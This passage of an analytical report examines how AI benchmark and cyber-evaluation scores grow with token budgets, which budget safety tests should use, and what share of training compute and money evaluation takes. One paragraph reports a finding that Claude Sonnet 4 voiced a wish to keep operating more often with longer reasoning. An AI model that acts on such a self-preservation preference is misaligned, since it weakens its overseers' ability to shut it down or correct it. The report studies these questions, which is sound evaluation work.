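For each attempt, the researchers noted how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. They then averaged over attempts to get a curve of score against token budget. Each point on the curve uses the best answer so far, so the curve never falls as the budget grows. When the researchers instead scored the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.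 The curves therefore show what a model can achieve if someone picks out its best answer.

The researchers also took the scores for small budgets from the early parts of long attempts. METR points out in a note on capability metrics that this gives the same results as separate runs at each budget only if a model's behaviour doesn't depend on its expected budget. A model told it has few tokens may plan differently.

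### Gains by benchmark

The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual published budget with scores at the study's cap. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens, calculated from the other figures.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
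| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the cap. Its total gain was small because its usual budget is already close to the cap, but for each tenfold increase in compute it gained almost as much as FrontierMath. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this work, starts from 1 million tokens rather than the usual budget and reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million. Someone who saw only one of these comparisons could easily misjudge how much extra compute helps on TerminalBench.

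The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from 12 tasks and the spread between models is almost as large as the average gain. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times larger added a third of a point. One plausible reason is that more tokens don't give a model medical knowledge it lacks, and it can't check its answer by trying it out. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the grading software may have reached its limit, or that their scaffold may not suit the task.

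Most attempts ended before using up their token budget. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of attempts on four of the benchmarks ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and at most 8% ran out of tokens. A larger budget would have made little difference to the attempts that ended in repetition, because the model had stopped producing new answers. On TerminalBench, though, about a third of attempts used up the budget.

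### One long attempt or ten short ones

The experiments described so far put the extra compute into a single attempt, which researchers call serial scaling. An evaluator can also split the same tokens among several independent attempts, which is called parallel scaling. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of the budget each, and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it.

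Splitting the same token budget raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on HLE, and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where a longer attempt had helped very little. The researchers counted any HealthBench score above the median as a success. On the other three benchmarks, splitting the budget added 3 to 6 points.

Part of that HealthBench gain may come from random grading errors. The differences between the grader's scores and the consensus of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The researchers argue that this can't explain the gain, because the errors went equally in both directions. But the model succeeds if any of ten attempts passes, so errors that raise a score matter more than errors that lower one, and the two may not cancel out. On HLE, the researchers found only one false positive among 2,186 wrong answers, so the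 gain there is more reliable.

Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only when each attempt still has enough tokens to make progress. Splitting helped on HealthBench once the total budget reached about 23,000 tokens, and on HLE once it reached about 219,000. On the three benchmarks that involve working with tools, the total had to be at least 5 million. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

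Letting a model resubmit also raised scores on every benchmark, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on HLE. Feedback mattered most on HLE, where resubmission added 25 points if the model was told whether its answer was right and 9 if it wasn't. Evaluators who use the same amount of compute can therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model. Yet of the 61 published sources on these benchmarks that the researchers collected, including system cards and leaderboards, 42 gave no token budget.

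### Results in cybersecurity

Extra compute has made a large difference in tests of hacking ability. In March 2026, AISI and the AI security company Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each ran a selection of its private tests on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of interaction. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical in the field, while older models benefited less.

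About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. If that percentage applies to the full suite of 70-odd tasks, it amounts to about six. That is a small number, but the hardest tasks matter most when evaluators want to know the limit of what a model can do.

Each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

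The effect of a larger budget varied in other groups' experiments. Lyptus Research raised the budget of GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 to 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of hacking task the model could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that doubling the spending cap on DeepSeek v4 Flash added 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9. On the same paper's test of defensive skills, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using about a tenth of the tokens the DeepSeek models used.

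The two AISI tests in the McFadyen study gave models larger token budgets. On the first, a set of 71 short hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

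AISI summarises a model's ability with a time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that the model completes at a stated success rate. At the frontier in mid-2026, the 80% time horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released in the preceding year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

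The 14-hour figure is rough. When AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, the longest task in its suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI had kept the 2.5-million-token cap to compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the best models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. The July estimate at 50 million tokens uses a statistical fit that works better at such high success rates, but it still extends past the longest task.

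If the two figures are even approximately right, evaluators who use a small token budget get much less warning. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon at 2.5 million tokens had been doubling every 4.7 months. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, so at that rate an evaluator who tested only at the small budget would first see a 14-hour horizon about 13 months late. Bova's *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* simulates this kind of delay, using trends in evaluation costs and AI ability to estimate how late evaluators with limited resources notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

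### Tokens and task length

Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI compared the two across 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task it took the most economical success by any model, so that wasteful attempts wouldn't distort the result. The relationship is approximately a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human time)^α

Here k is a constant and AISI's fitted α is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

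Of all the evidence on evaluation compute, this comes closest to a fixed input requirement. A long task has many steps, and a model that runs out of tokens halfway fails however able it is. The requirement isn't rigid, though, because AISI found a lot of variation around the trend and expects that the trend may shift as models improve. AISI has tested only two kinds of work, and in July it described the full analysis as forthcoming. Its rule of thumb, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, is also steeper than its own formula. The fitted exponents imply that a task 60 times as long needs only 18 to 60 times as many tokens.

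Tokens don't seem to be the only limit on task length either. If they were, a budget 20 times larger would let a model complete tasks at least 20 times longer, but the time horizon at the frontier grew about sevenfold. When Lyptus gave its model five times as many tokens, the horizon grew by a factor of 3.4. The comparison is loose, because the power law describes the success that uses the fewest tokens, while a time horizon requires regular success. Still, it suggests that on longer tasks, models often fail for other reasons before their tokens run out, such as making a mistake they can't recover from.

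The power law relates evaluation compute to task length, not to training compute. Whether evaluation compute stays a fixed share of training compute therefore depends on how quickly the tasks that evaluators need to set lengthen as training compute grows. If the required length grows as C^γ, where C is training compute, then tokens grow as C^(αγ), which is proportional to C only if αγ = 1. For AISI's range of α, γ would have to be between 1.0 and 1.4, and none of these experiments measures γ.

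Evaluation and training compute could still grow together for a while. A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold in a year, so the tokens needed for the longest tasks would grow between 3.5-fold and sixfold. If a company's training compute grew at a similar rate, its evaluation share would look constant until one of the rates changed. Tokens are an imperfect measure of compute, because each one takes more operations in a larger model.

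### Plateaus and the Leontief kink

With training compute and labour fixed, the Leontief function predicts that output rises linearly with evaluation compute up to a kink, whose position depends on training compute, and then stays flat. A plateau in a score resembles the flat part, so HealthBench alone could be mistaken for a Leontief test in which a model can use at most 16,000 tokens.

If a model needed evaluation compute in fixed proportion to its training compute, its scores would level off at the same budget on every test. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both levelled off within 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, but both were still improving at 50 million tokens on the hacking puzzles. The useful budget therefore differed by a factor of more than 3,000 for each model, with no change in training compute. Even on HealthBench, splitting the budget between ten attempts gave a much higher score.

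The budget at which performance plateaus doesn't shift in a consistent direction with newer models. On FrontierMath, newer models generally kept improving up to larger budgets than older ones, as a Leontief function would predict if the newer models had more training compute. On The Last Ones, however, both the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

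Most of the improvement between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. On four of six benchmarks, newer models also used fewer tokens on tasks that older ones could already do. On the hacking puzzles that every model could solve, the regression estimates imply that the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, released a year earlier. So repeating the same test on each new model may take fewer tokens each time, but finding a model's limit takes more.

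Evaluators also can't recognise a plateau without running past the point where it begins. The study's rule compares the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and treats growth as weak if the difference amounts to less than one point per tenfold increase. When growth is weak, the second half of the budget mainly serves to check that more compute wouldn't help. That check justifies the claim that a low score reflects the model, so the extra compute isn't wasted as it would be beyond the kink in a Leontief function.

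Extra compute can make a model behave worse in a safety evaluation. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a wish to keep operating more often when it had a longer reasoning budget. Most of the models it tested behaved the same at every length, but Anthropic concluded that safety evaluations should cover both short and long reasoning. Tests of what a model tends to do may therefore need a range of compute budgets.

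None of these experiments varies training compute in a controlled way, so they can't measure how well training compute and evaluation compute substitute for each other. The six models in the main experiment differ in data, training methods and post-training as well as size, so a difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 can't be attributed to training compute. A proper test would involve training a family of models by the same method at several scales, then evaluating each with several amounts of evaluation compute. This would be extremely expensive with frontier models, but smaller models might show the pattern.

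MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* offers a hint about a related question, whether inference compute can substitute for training compute. On three science and mathematics benchmarks, reasoning models did as well as ordinary models of similar scale would have done with ten times the training compute. Inference compute can thus replace some training compute in producing a score, although reasoning models also receive extra training. A developer still can't make up for an inadequate evaluation by training a larger model.

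### Which budget to use

If a model's score depends on its budget, a company has to choose the budget at which a dangerous result counts. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. He wants companies to report performance as a curve over compute and to update their safety frameworks to account for realistic use at high budgets. In *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, an interview on the No Priors podcast, he says that existing policies cover what a model can do but don't specify whether it has $10 or $10 million to work with.

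Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as a mode that explores several hypotheses in parallel, and credits this for scores of 41.0% on HLE and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. After an update, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported 48.4% and 84.6% on the same tests, though further training may account for some of the increase. To the extent that such a mode is the ordinary model with more inference compute, a safety evaluation of the ordinary model at a modest compute budget doesn't cover it.

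Evaluating the new mode before its launch would help, but it might come too late, because a customer with enough money could already have run the ordinary model many times in parallel and kept the best result. On this argument, developers should test at the larger budget before they release the ordinary model, and a later mode that stays within that budget needs less testing of its own. But whatever budget a developer chooses, someone could spend more. If scores on the hardest tasks keep rising with the logarithm of compute, a developer who tests at $10,000 per task can't say what happens at $10 million.

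One reply is to limit evaluation compute to what real misusers could afford, which is close to the EU Code's existing standard for elicitation. Cerruti argues for a version of this in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, assuming attackers who adapt their methods and spend whatever makes economic sense. Even small sums can matter. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* estimates that an attacker with less than $36 of computing time could raise an agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40%.

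Irregular's measure of cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, could help to set the limit. In the March 2026 experiments, this figure fell at first as budgets grew, because more attempts succeeded, and then rose as more of the tokens went into hopeless attempts. Evaluators could stop once a success costs more than it would be worth to an attacker. That seems reasonable for ordinary fraud, but it is less reassuring when a single success could do enormous harm or when the attacker is a government.

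Such a limit depends on how much money attackers have and the price of tokens, so it can rise even after a model is released. For the risk that a model acts on aims of its own, there may be no attacker, and the relevant budget is then probably the most compute that anyone, including the developer, expects to give the model in real use.

AISI is working on a more empirical answer, which it calls a minimum informative budget. Evaluators would keep raising the budget until further increases no longer helped the model complete harder tasks. They could then distinguish between a model that can't do a task and one that ran out of tokens. The idea is attractive because evaluators would use the model's results to decide when to stop, not a ratio to training compute. Judging by the titles on its blog up to late October 2026, AISI doesn't seem to have published a finished definition.

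The definition will have to cover curves that never flatten. METR points out that the score at a plateau isn't well defined in that case. Scores on the hacking puzzles, for example, kept rising at every budget up to 50 million tokens. Evaluators would then have to stop at some budget and report that the true limit is higher. AISI is trying to forecast performance at large budgets from runs with smaller ones, which could extend the curve if the forecasts prove reliable.

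Cheaper tests can predict the results of some expensive ones well. *PACE* (2026) selects questions from simple benchmarks whose scores best predict a model's results on four benchmarks of longer, tool-using work. Across 14 models, the average error was under 4 points, at less than 1% of the cost. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts whether an attempt will succeed and stops it early, which saves tokens while largely preserving measured success rates. Both methods suit routine comparisons better than searching for dangerous capabilities. A predictor fitted to past results has little relevant data when a new model is the first to solve a task, and a method that ends unpromising attempts could miss a success that comes only after 30 million tokens.

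A curve can also flatten because the test has run out of hard tasks. A model that solves everything in a suite will show no further gain from compute, and evaluators could mistake this for a limit on its ability. To find the smallest informative compute budget, they need tasks that the model fails, and for the best models these increasingly have to be long. People have to write these tasks and time experts doing them. AISI had only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and no amount of extra compute on those tasks would show how much further Mythos Preview could go.

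## Evaluation's share of compute and money

Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, while a test attempt that uses 50 million is large by the standards of most benchmarks. Each training token also takes about three times as much compute as a token in a test. On a rough calculation, even a generous set of tests uses less than a thousandth of the training compute. A developer could run several times as many tests with little effect on its budget, but the same set can be too expensive for a university.

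### Deriving the share

A language model's parameters are the numbers that developers adjust in training. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token to run. Training also involves working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about another 4N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses these approximations to put training at about 6N operations per token. With D training tokens and T evaluation tokens, this gives

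training compute ≈ 6ND

evaluation compute ≈ 2NT

evaluation share ≈ 2NT/(6ND) = T/(3D)

The number of parameters, N, cancels out of the ratio of evaluation compute to training compute. A model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to test, but also ten times as much to train on the same text. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models, N is the number of parameters used per token, and it still cancels.

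Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks five times each, using 50 million tokens per attempt, the cap on AISI's hacking puzzles. The evaluation then uses 25 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, lists about 15 trillion training tokens for each of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3-70B. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so for a model trained on that much text, the evaluation share is 25 billion divided by 45 trillion, or about 0.06%. To reach 1%, the evaluator would need 450 billion tokens, 18 times as many.

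The inference study by McFadyen and colleagues gives a similar figure. If every attempt in their main experiment had run to its cap, each model would have used about 55 billion tokens. That would take 0.12% of the compute needed to train the model on 15 trillion tokens. Most attempts stopped well before the cap, so the true share was lower.

Some newer tests are much longer. AISI mentions Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch and a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens. A hundred tasks of that length, with five attempts at each, would bring the share to 1.1%.

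### What the formula leaves out

T/(3D) counts every token in a test as new text, but most of an agent's input is text the model has already processed. At each step, the scaffold usually sends the model the whole conversation so far. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received about 2.5 million tokens of input. Providers avoid most of the repeated work by caching the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. With perfect caching, the model in this example would process only 100,000 tokens, about a twenty-fifth of the total. A share based on all the tokens sent is therefore closer to an upper limit.

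Rereading still costs money when the input is cached. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each, with the same scaffold. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost even with caching. T was also hard to predict. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task, although the most expensive of a model's four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Every model underestimated its own token use when asked to predict it in advance.

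Each token takes more compute in a long conversation, because the model compares it with the tokens before it. In the standard design, this increases the basic 2N operations per token by a fraction n/(12d), where n is the length of the conversation in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values representing each token. For a width of 12,000 and a conversation of 130,000 tokens, the length at which AISI's software summarised the record, the increase is 90%. Developers do most pre-training on shorter texts, so long conversations could nearly double evaluation's share of compute. Under the formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the percentage increase is inversely proportional to the cube root of N, so it is half as large in a model eight times larger.

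The training side of the ratio also omits reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks after pre-training and developers reward good results. For a model with N parameters, each token takes about 2N FLOP to generate and up to 6N more to learn from. Including this compute would lower the evaluation share, perhaps by a lot for models that reason at length.

Equal numbers of operations can also take different amounts of chip time. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training, but less in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. Evaluation also consists mostly of generating text. If chips run evaluations at half their pre-training speed, 0.06% of operations takes about 0.11% of chip time.

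Evaluators also use models other than the one they are testing to grade answers or play the part of a user or an attacker. McFadyen and colleagues left grading tokens out of their counts. Grading can be expensive. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the agent's model use at about $8,000. Grading adds $1,320 with a small model as judge, but would add about $16,600 with a larger one. When the judge differs in size from the model under test, N no longer cancels.

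In other tests, the agent needs chips of its own. METR's RE-Bench gives an agent seven research problems, with up to eight hours on one to six of Nvidia's H100 chips for each. A full pass takes 56 to 336 chip-hours, none of which appear in T. Tests of this kind are the most likely to need compute in proportion to training, because small experiments may not show whether an AI system can improve the training of frontier models. Evaluators may have to let the system try its ideas in larger and larger training runs, far beyond the scale of RE-Bench.

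### When the share stays constant

The share T/(3D) stays constant only if evaluation tokens (T) grow as fast as training tokens (D). With a fixed set of tests, T doesn't grow, so the share falls as D grows.

How fast it falls depends on how fast D grows. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year since 2010. Its figures for GPT-3 in 2020 and Qwen3 in April 2025 imply slower growth, about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If developers divided that growth equally between parameters and training tokens, D would grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold a year. A range of 2.2- to 3.7-fold a year seems reasonable for D's growth.

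Tests that keep up with models need longer tasks. AISI estimates that time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, its power law implies that tokens per task grow by a factor of about 3.5 to 6 a year. The table starts from the worked example's share of 0.06% and shows the share three years later if the number of tasks and attempts stays the same.

| Tokens per task | D grows 2.2-fold a year | D grows 3.7-fold a year |
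|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| 3.5-fold a year | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 5.9-fold a year | 1.0% | 0.22% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, since they extend rough trends well beyond the data. They show that the share could rise or fall more than tenfold in three years, depending on how fast the tasks lengthen.

If time horizons double every 4.7 months and D grows 3.7-fold a year, the share stays constant only if the exponent in AISI's power law is 0.74, which is within AISI's estimated range of about 0.7 to 1.0. The constant share would then be a coincidence of separate trends rather than a technical need.

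Such trends can change quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which implies that tokens per task grow only 2.1-fold to 2.8-fold a year. Evaluation's share would then fall, because D grows 3.7-fold a year. Three months later, AISI shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than that trend predicted.

The calculation also assumes that every task gets longer. An evaluator might lengthen only the hardest tasks and keep the short ones to check that a model still has its basic skills. If ten of the hundred tasks need 5.9 times as many tokens after a year and the rest stay the same, the total rises by about half. That is less than the growth in D, so the evaluation share would fall at first.

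Task length is only loosely related to token use. Bai and colleagues compared experts' estimates of how long each software problem would take a person with the number of tokens models used. The rank correlation was only 0.32, and about 7% of tasks rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. AISI's tasks cover a wider range of lengths, which makes a trend easier to see, but the power law poorly predicts how much compute any one task needs.

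### What benchmarks cost

Prices provide a check on the formula. AISI reports that hacking attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost $10 on average and that none reached $60. At the average price, the 500 attempts in the worked example would cost $5,000. That is 0.005% of the cost of training a $100 million model, about a tenth of the share the formula gives. Much of the difference is probably because attempts can finish before reaching the cap and cached input is cheap.

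Hugging Face's April 2026 survey collects prices for a wider range of tests. The lowest is 12 cents, for running an agent (a model with its scaffold) on one science benchmark. The highest is $10,926, for running one language model on HELM, a large set of tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Solves 338 scientific programming problems | $0.12 to $625 |
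| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customer service | $0.31 to $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces results from 45 papers | $2 to $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Completes 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
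| PaperBench | Replicates 20 machine-learning papers | about $9,500 |

Most of these tests measure useful abilities rather than dangerous ones, and several use older models, but they are still a fair guide to the cost of running an agent through a long list of tasks. A safety evaluation that required laboratory trials or expert attackers could cost far more, though little of the extra money would go to compute.

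Many of the prices come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project that runs agents under common conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. The models used about 2.5 billion tokens, a tenth of the number in the worked example. After the leaderboard had grown, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the total at about $46,000 for 242 runs, each of one agent on one benchmark. The median cost of running one agent on eight of the benchmarks was about $800.

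Prices differ widely even when the tasks are the same. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold, which scored 40%, and $171 to run GPT-5 with another, which scored 42%. Hugging Face also reports a $22,000 comparison by a project called Exgentic, which found that costs varied 33-fold between agent configurations on identical tasks and that the choice of scaffold was a major cause.

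A 33-fold spread is evidence against a technologically fixed ratio. If technology fixed b, the Leontief function's requirement for evaluation compute, two competent teams that tested the same model on the same tasks would need similar amounts. The spread suggests that the amount depends heavily on how they set up the test. A regulator who took a ratio from one team's accounts could ask another team to use many times more compute than it needed, or far too little.

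The expensive configurations could be consistent with fixed proportions if they are simply wasteful, since the Leontief function describes the least compute that will do the job and a team can always use more. But that minimum depends on how good the scaffold is, and people have to build the scaffold. If a few weeks of engineering can cut the compute that a test needs, skilled labour is replacing compute, which fixed proportions rule out.

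Costs are also an imperfect measure of compute. When Kapoor and colleagues did their study, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and part of such a gap reflects pricing decisions. Token counts avoid this problem, but they also differ a lot between models. Bai and colleagues found that, with the same scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 problems that all eight solved, so the gap wasn't just due to some models using more tokens on problems they couldn't solve. The models that used more tokens tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly.

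A more expensive run isn't necessarily more informative, so an evaluation's cost is weak evidence of how thorough it was. In 21 of 36 comparisons on HAL, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lower. This doesn't contradict the gains that AISI found with millions of tokens, because the high setting for Anthropic's models on HAL was only about 4,000 reasoning tokens.

### When evaluation costs more than training

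Hugging Face argues that evaluation takes more compute than training for some models. One of its examples is Pythia, a family of small language models that the research group EleutherAI released for studying training. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, copies saved at different points in training, for each of 16 models. Running the same tests on every checkpoint rather than just one multiplies the ratio of evaluation compute to training compute by 154.

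The claim about Pythia goes back to a passing remark in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) that evaluation costs "may even surpass those of pretraining" when developers test checkpoints. The paper gives no figures, but the formula allows a rough check. EleutherAI trained each Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens. Each checkpoint would have to process about 5.8 billion tokens of tests for evaluation to use more compute than training. HELM, the benchmark the paper analyses, ranks models on 65,000 examples. Each example would have to be about 90,000 tokens long to reach that total, many times more than a Pythia model can process at once.

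The claim therefore looks doubtful in operations for tests of that kind. It may be right in chip-hours, because small models often leave much of a chip idle during testing. Under the formula, model size doesn't affect evaluation's share, although Hugging Face links the problem to small models. The share rises when the training run is short and the developer tests many checkpoints. Even for a frontier model, running the 25-billion-token suite at 154 checkpoints would take 8.6% as much compute as training. Testing only a few checkpoints would keep the share well below 1%.

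Hugging Face's other example is The Well, a collection of physics simulations for training models that predict how fluids, stars and other systems change. In *The Well*, Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024) trained several types of small model on its datasets, for up to 12 hours each on one H100. Hugging Face calculates that a new type of model needs 80 such runs, one for each of 16 datasets at each of five learning rates (how quickly training adjusts the parameters). That comes to 960 chip-hours, or about $2,400, compared with 12 chip-hours to train one model once.

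The 80-to-1 ratio comes from counting training as evaluation. Each run trains a new model, and the researcher is evaluating the design these models share. Testing a finished model on data it hasn't seen takes little time. If all 80 runs count as training, evaluation is a tiny share of the total. Ohana and colleagues describe their 12-hour limit as a reasonable budget for a scientist trying out machine learning, so another researcher could choose a different limit.

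A frontier safety evaluation usually tests one finished model and perhaps a few earlier versions. Hugging Face estimates that training such a model costs $50 million to $100 million. PaperBench, at about $9,500, would be 0.02% of the lower figure, and all of HAL's original runs together would be 0.08%. A hundred evaluations as expensive as PaperBench would cost less than 2% of a $50 million training run.

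### Which compute to divide by

The ratios so far have compared evaluation with the training run that produced the model. But most of a company's research compute goes to small experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. All three estimates are uncertain, but in each case final runs were clearly a minority of the spending.

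Suppose OpenAI had spent $5 million on compute to evaluate the models it released in 2024. That would equal 1% of the about $500 million it spent on final training runs, and 0.1% of the $5 billion it spent on all R&D compute. The share would be even smaller if the total included the compute that serves customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for its products.

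A rule based on the final training run would treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to risk. If the rule required 1% of final training spending, MiniMax would have to devote more than twice as large a share of its R&D compute to evaluation as OpenAI. A company could also reduce the evaluation required of it by reorganising its research. If it used more compute on synthetic data and then trained on that data for a shorter time, its final run would shrink, though the model might be just as dangerous.

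Total R&D compute would be harder to manipulate in this way, but it isn't tied to any particular model. A company might run thousands of experiments that never lead to a system worth testing. It would be odd to require more evaluation of a released model because the research behind it included more of these experiments.

Staff costs also complicate comparisons of spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, broke down the development costs of four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49%, and most of the rest went on hardware. The benchmark prices above exclude the cost of the people who set up the tests and read the results, so comparing those prices with a full development budget would understate evaluation's share of spending.

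None of these sources gives a figure for how much compute a frontier laboratory uses on its own evaluations. Denain and Wu say that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. They could estimate allocations for MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies had reported their R&D compute spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and they still had to estimate the training runs. The 0.06% in the worked example is therefore the share for a plausible set of tests, and a real laboratory's share could be several times higher or lower.

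If developers had to disclose their evaluation compute, the rules would need to specify whether grading and failed runs count, and how to separate safety tests from the benchmarks that researchers run every day. Otherwise, two companies doing the same work could report very different shares.

### The cost to outsiders

The 0.06% is a share of the developer's budget. An outside evaluator pays for the same tests from its own budget, which doesn't grow when a company trains a larger model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined, so they left it out. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, which makes that model, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to $20,000 about every 16 seconds.

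Outside evaluators may also pay more for the same compute. They usually buy tokens at the developer's public price, which can include a profit, while the developer needs only time on chips it already owns or rents. Kapoor and colleagues had grants from several funders and credits from OpenAI to run its models. Such credits reduce evaluators' expenses but leave them partly dependent on the companies whose products they test.

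Publishable research costs more because it needs several models and repeated runs. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI built a version called PaperBench Code-Dev, partly because many groups can't afford the full benchmark. It costs about $4,200, but it only checks the code that an agent writes and doesn't run it. Outsiders who can only afford Code-Dev therefore get weaker evidence about whether an agent can do the research.

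Old tests are getting cheaper to run. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, and Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. But the most informative tests are getting longer. AISI expects tasks that take a person a week to need billions of tokens. Its attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost $10 on average, which implies a price of at least 20 cents per million tokens. At that minimum price, 500 attempts of a billion tokens each would cost $100,000, or 0.1% of a $100 million training run. That is a small expense for a developer, but more than twice what the original HAL study cost.

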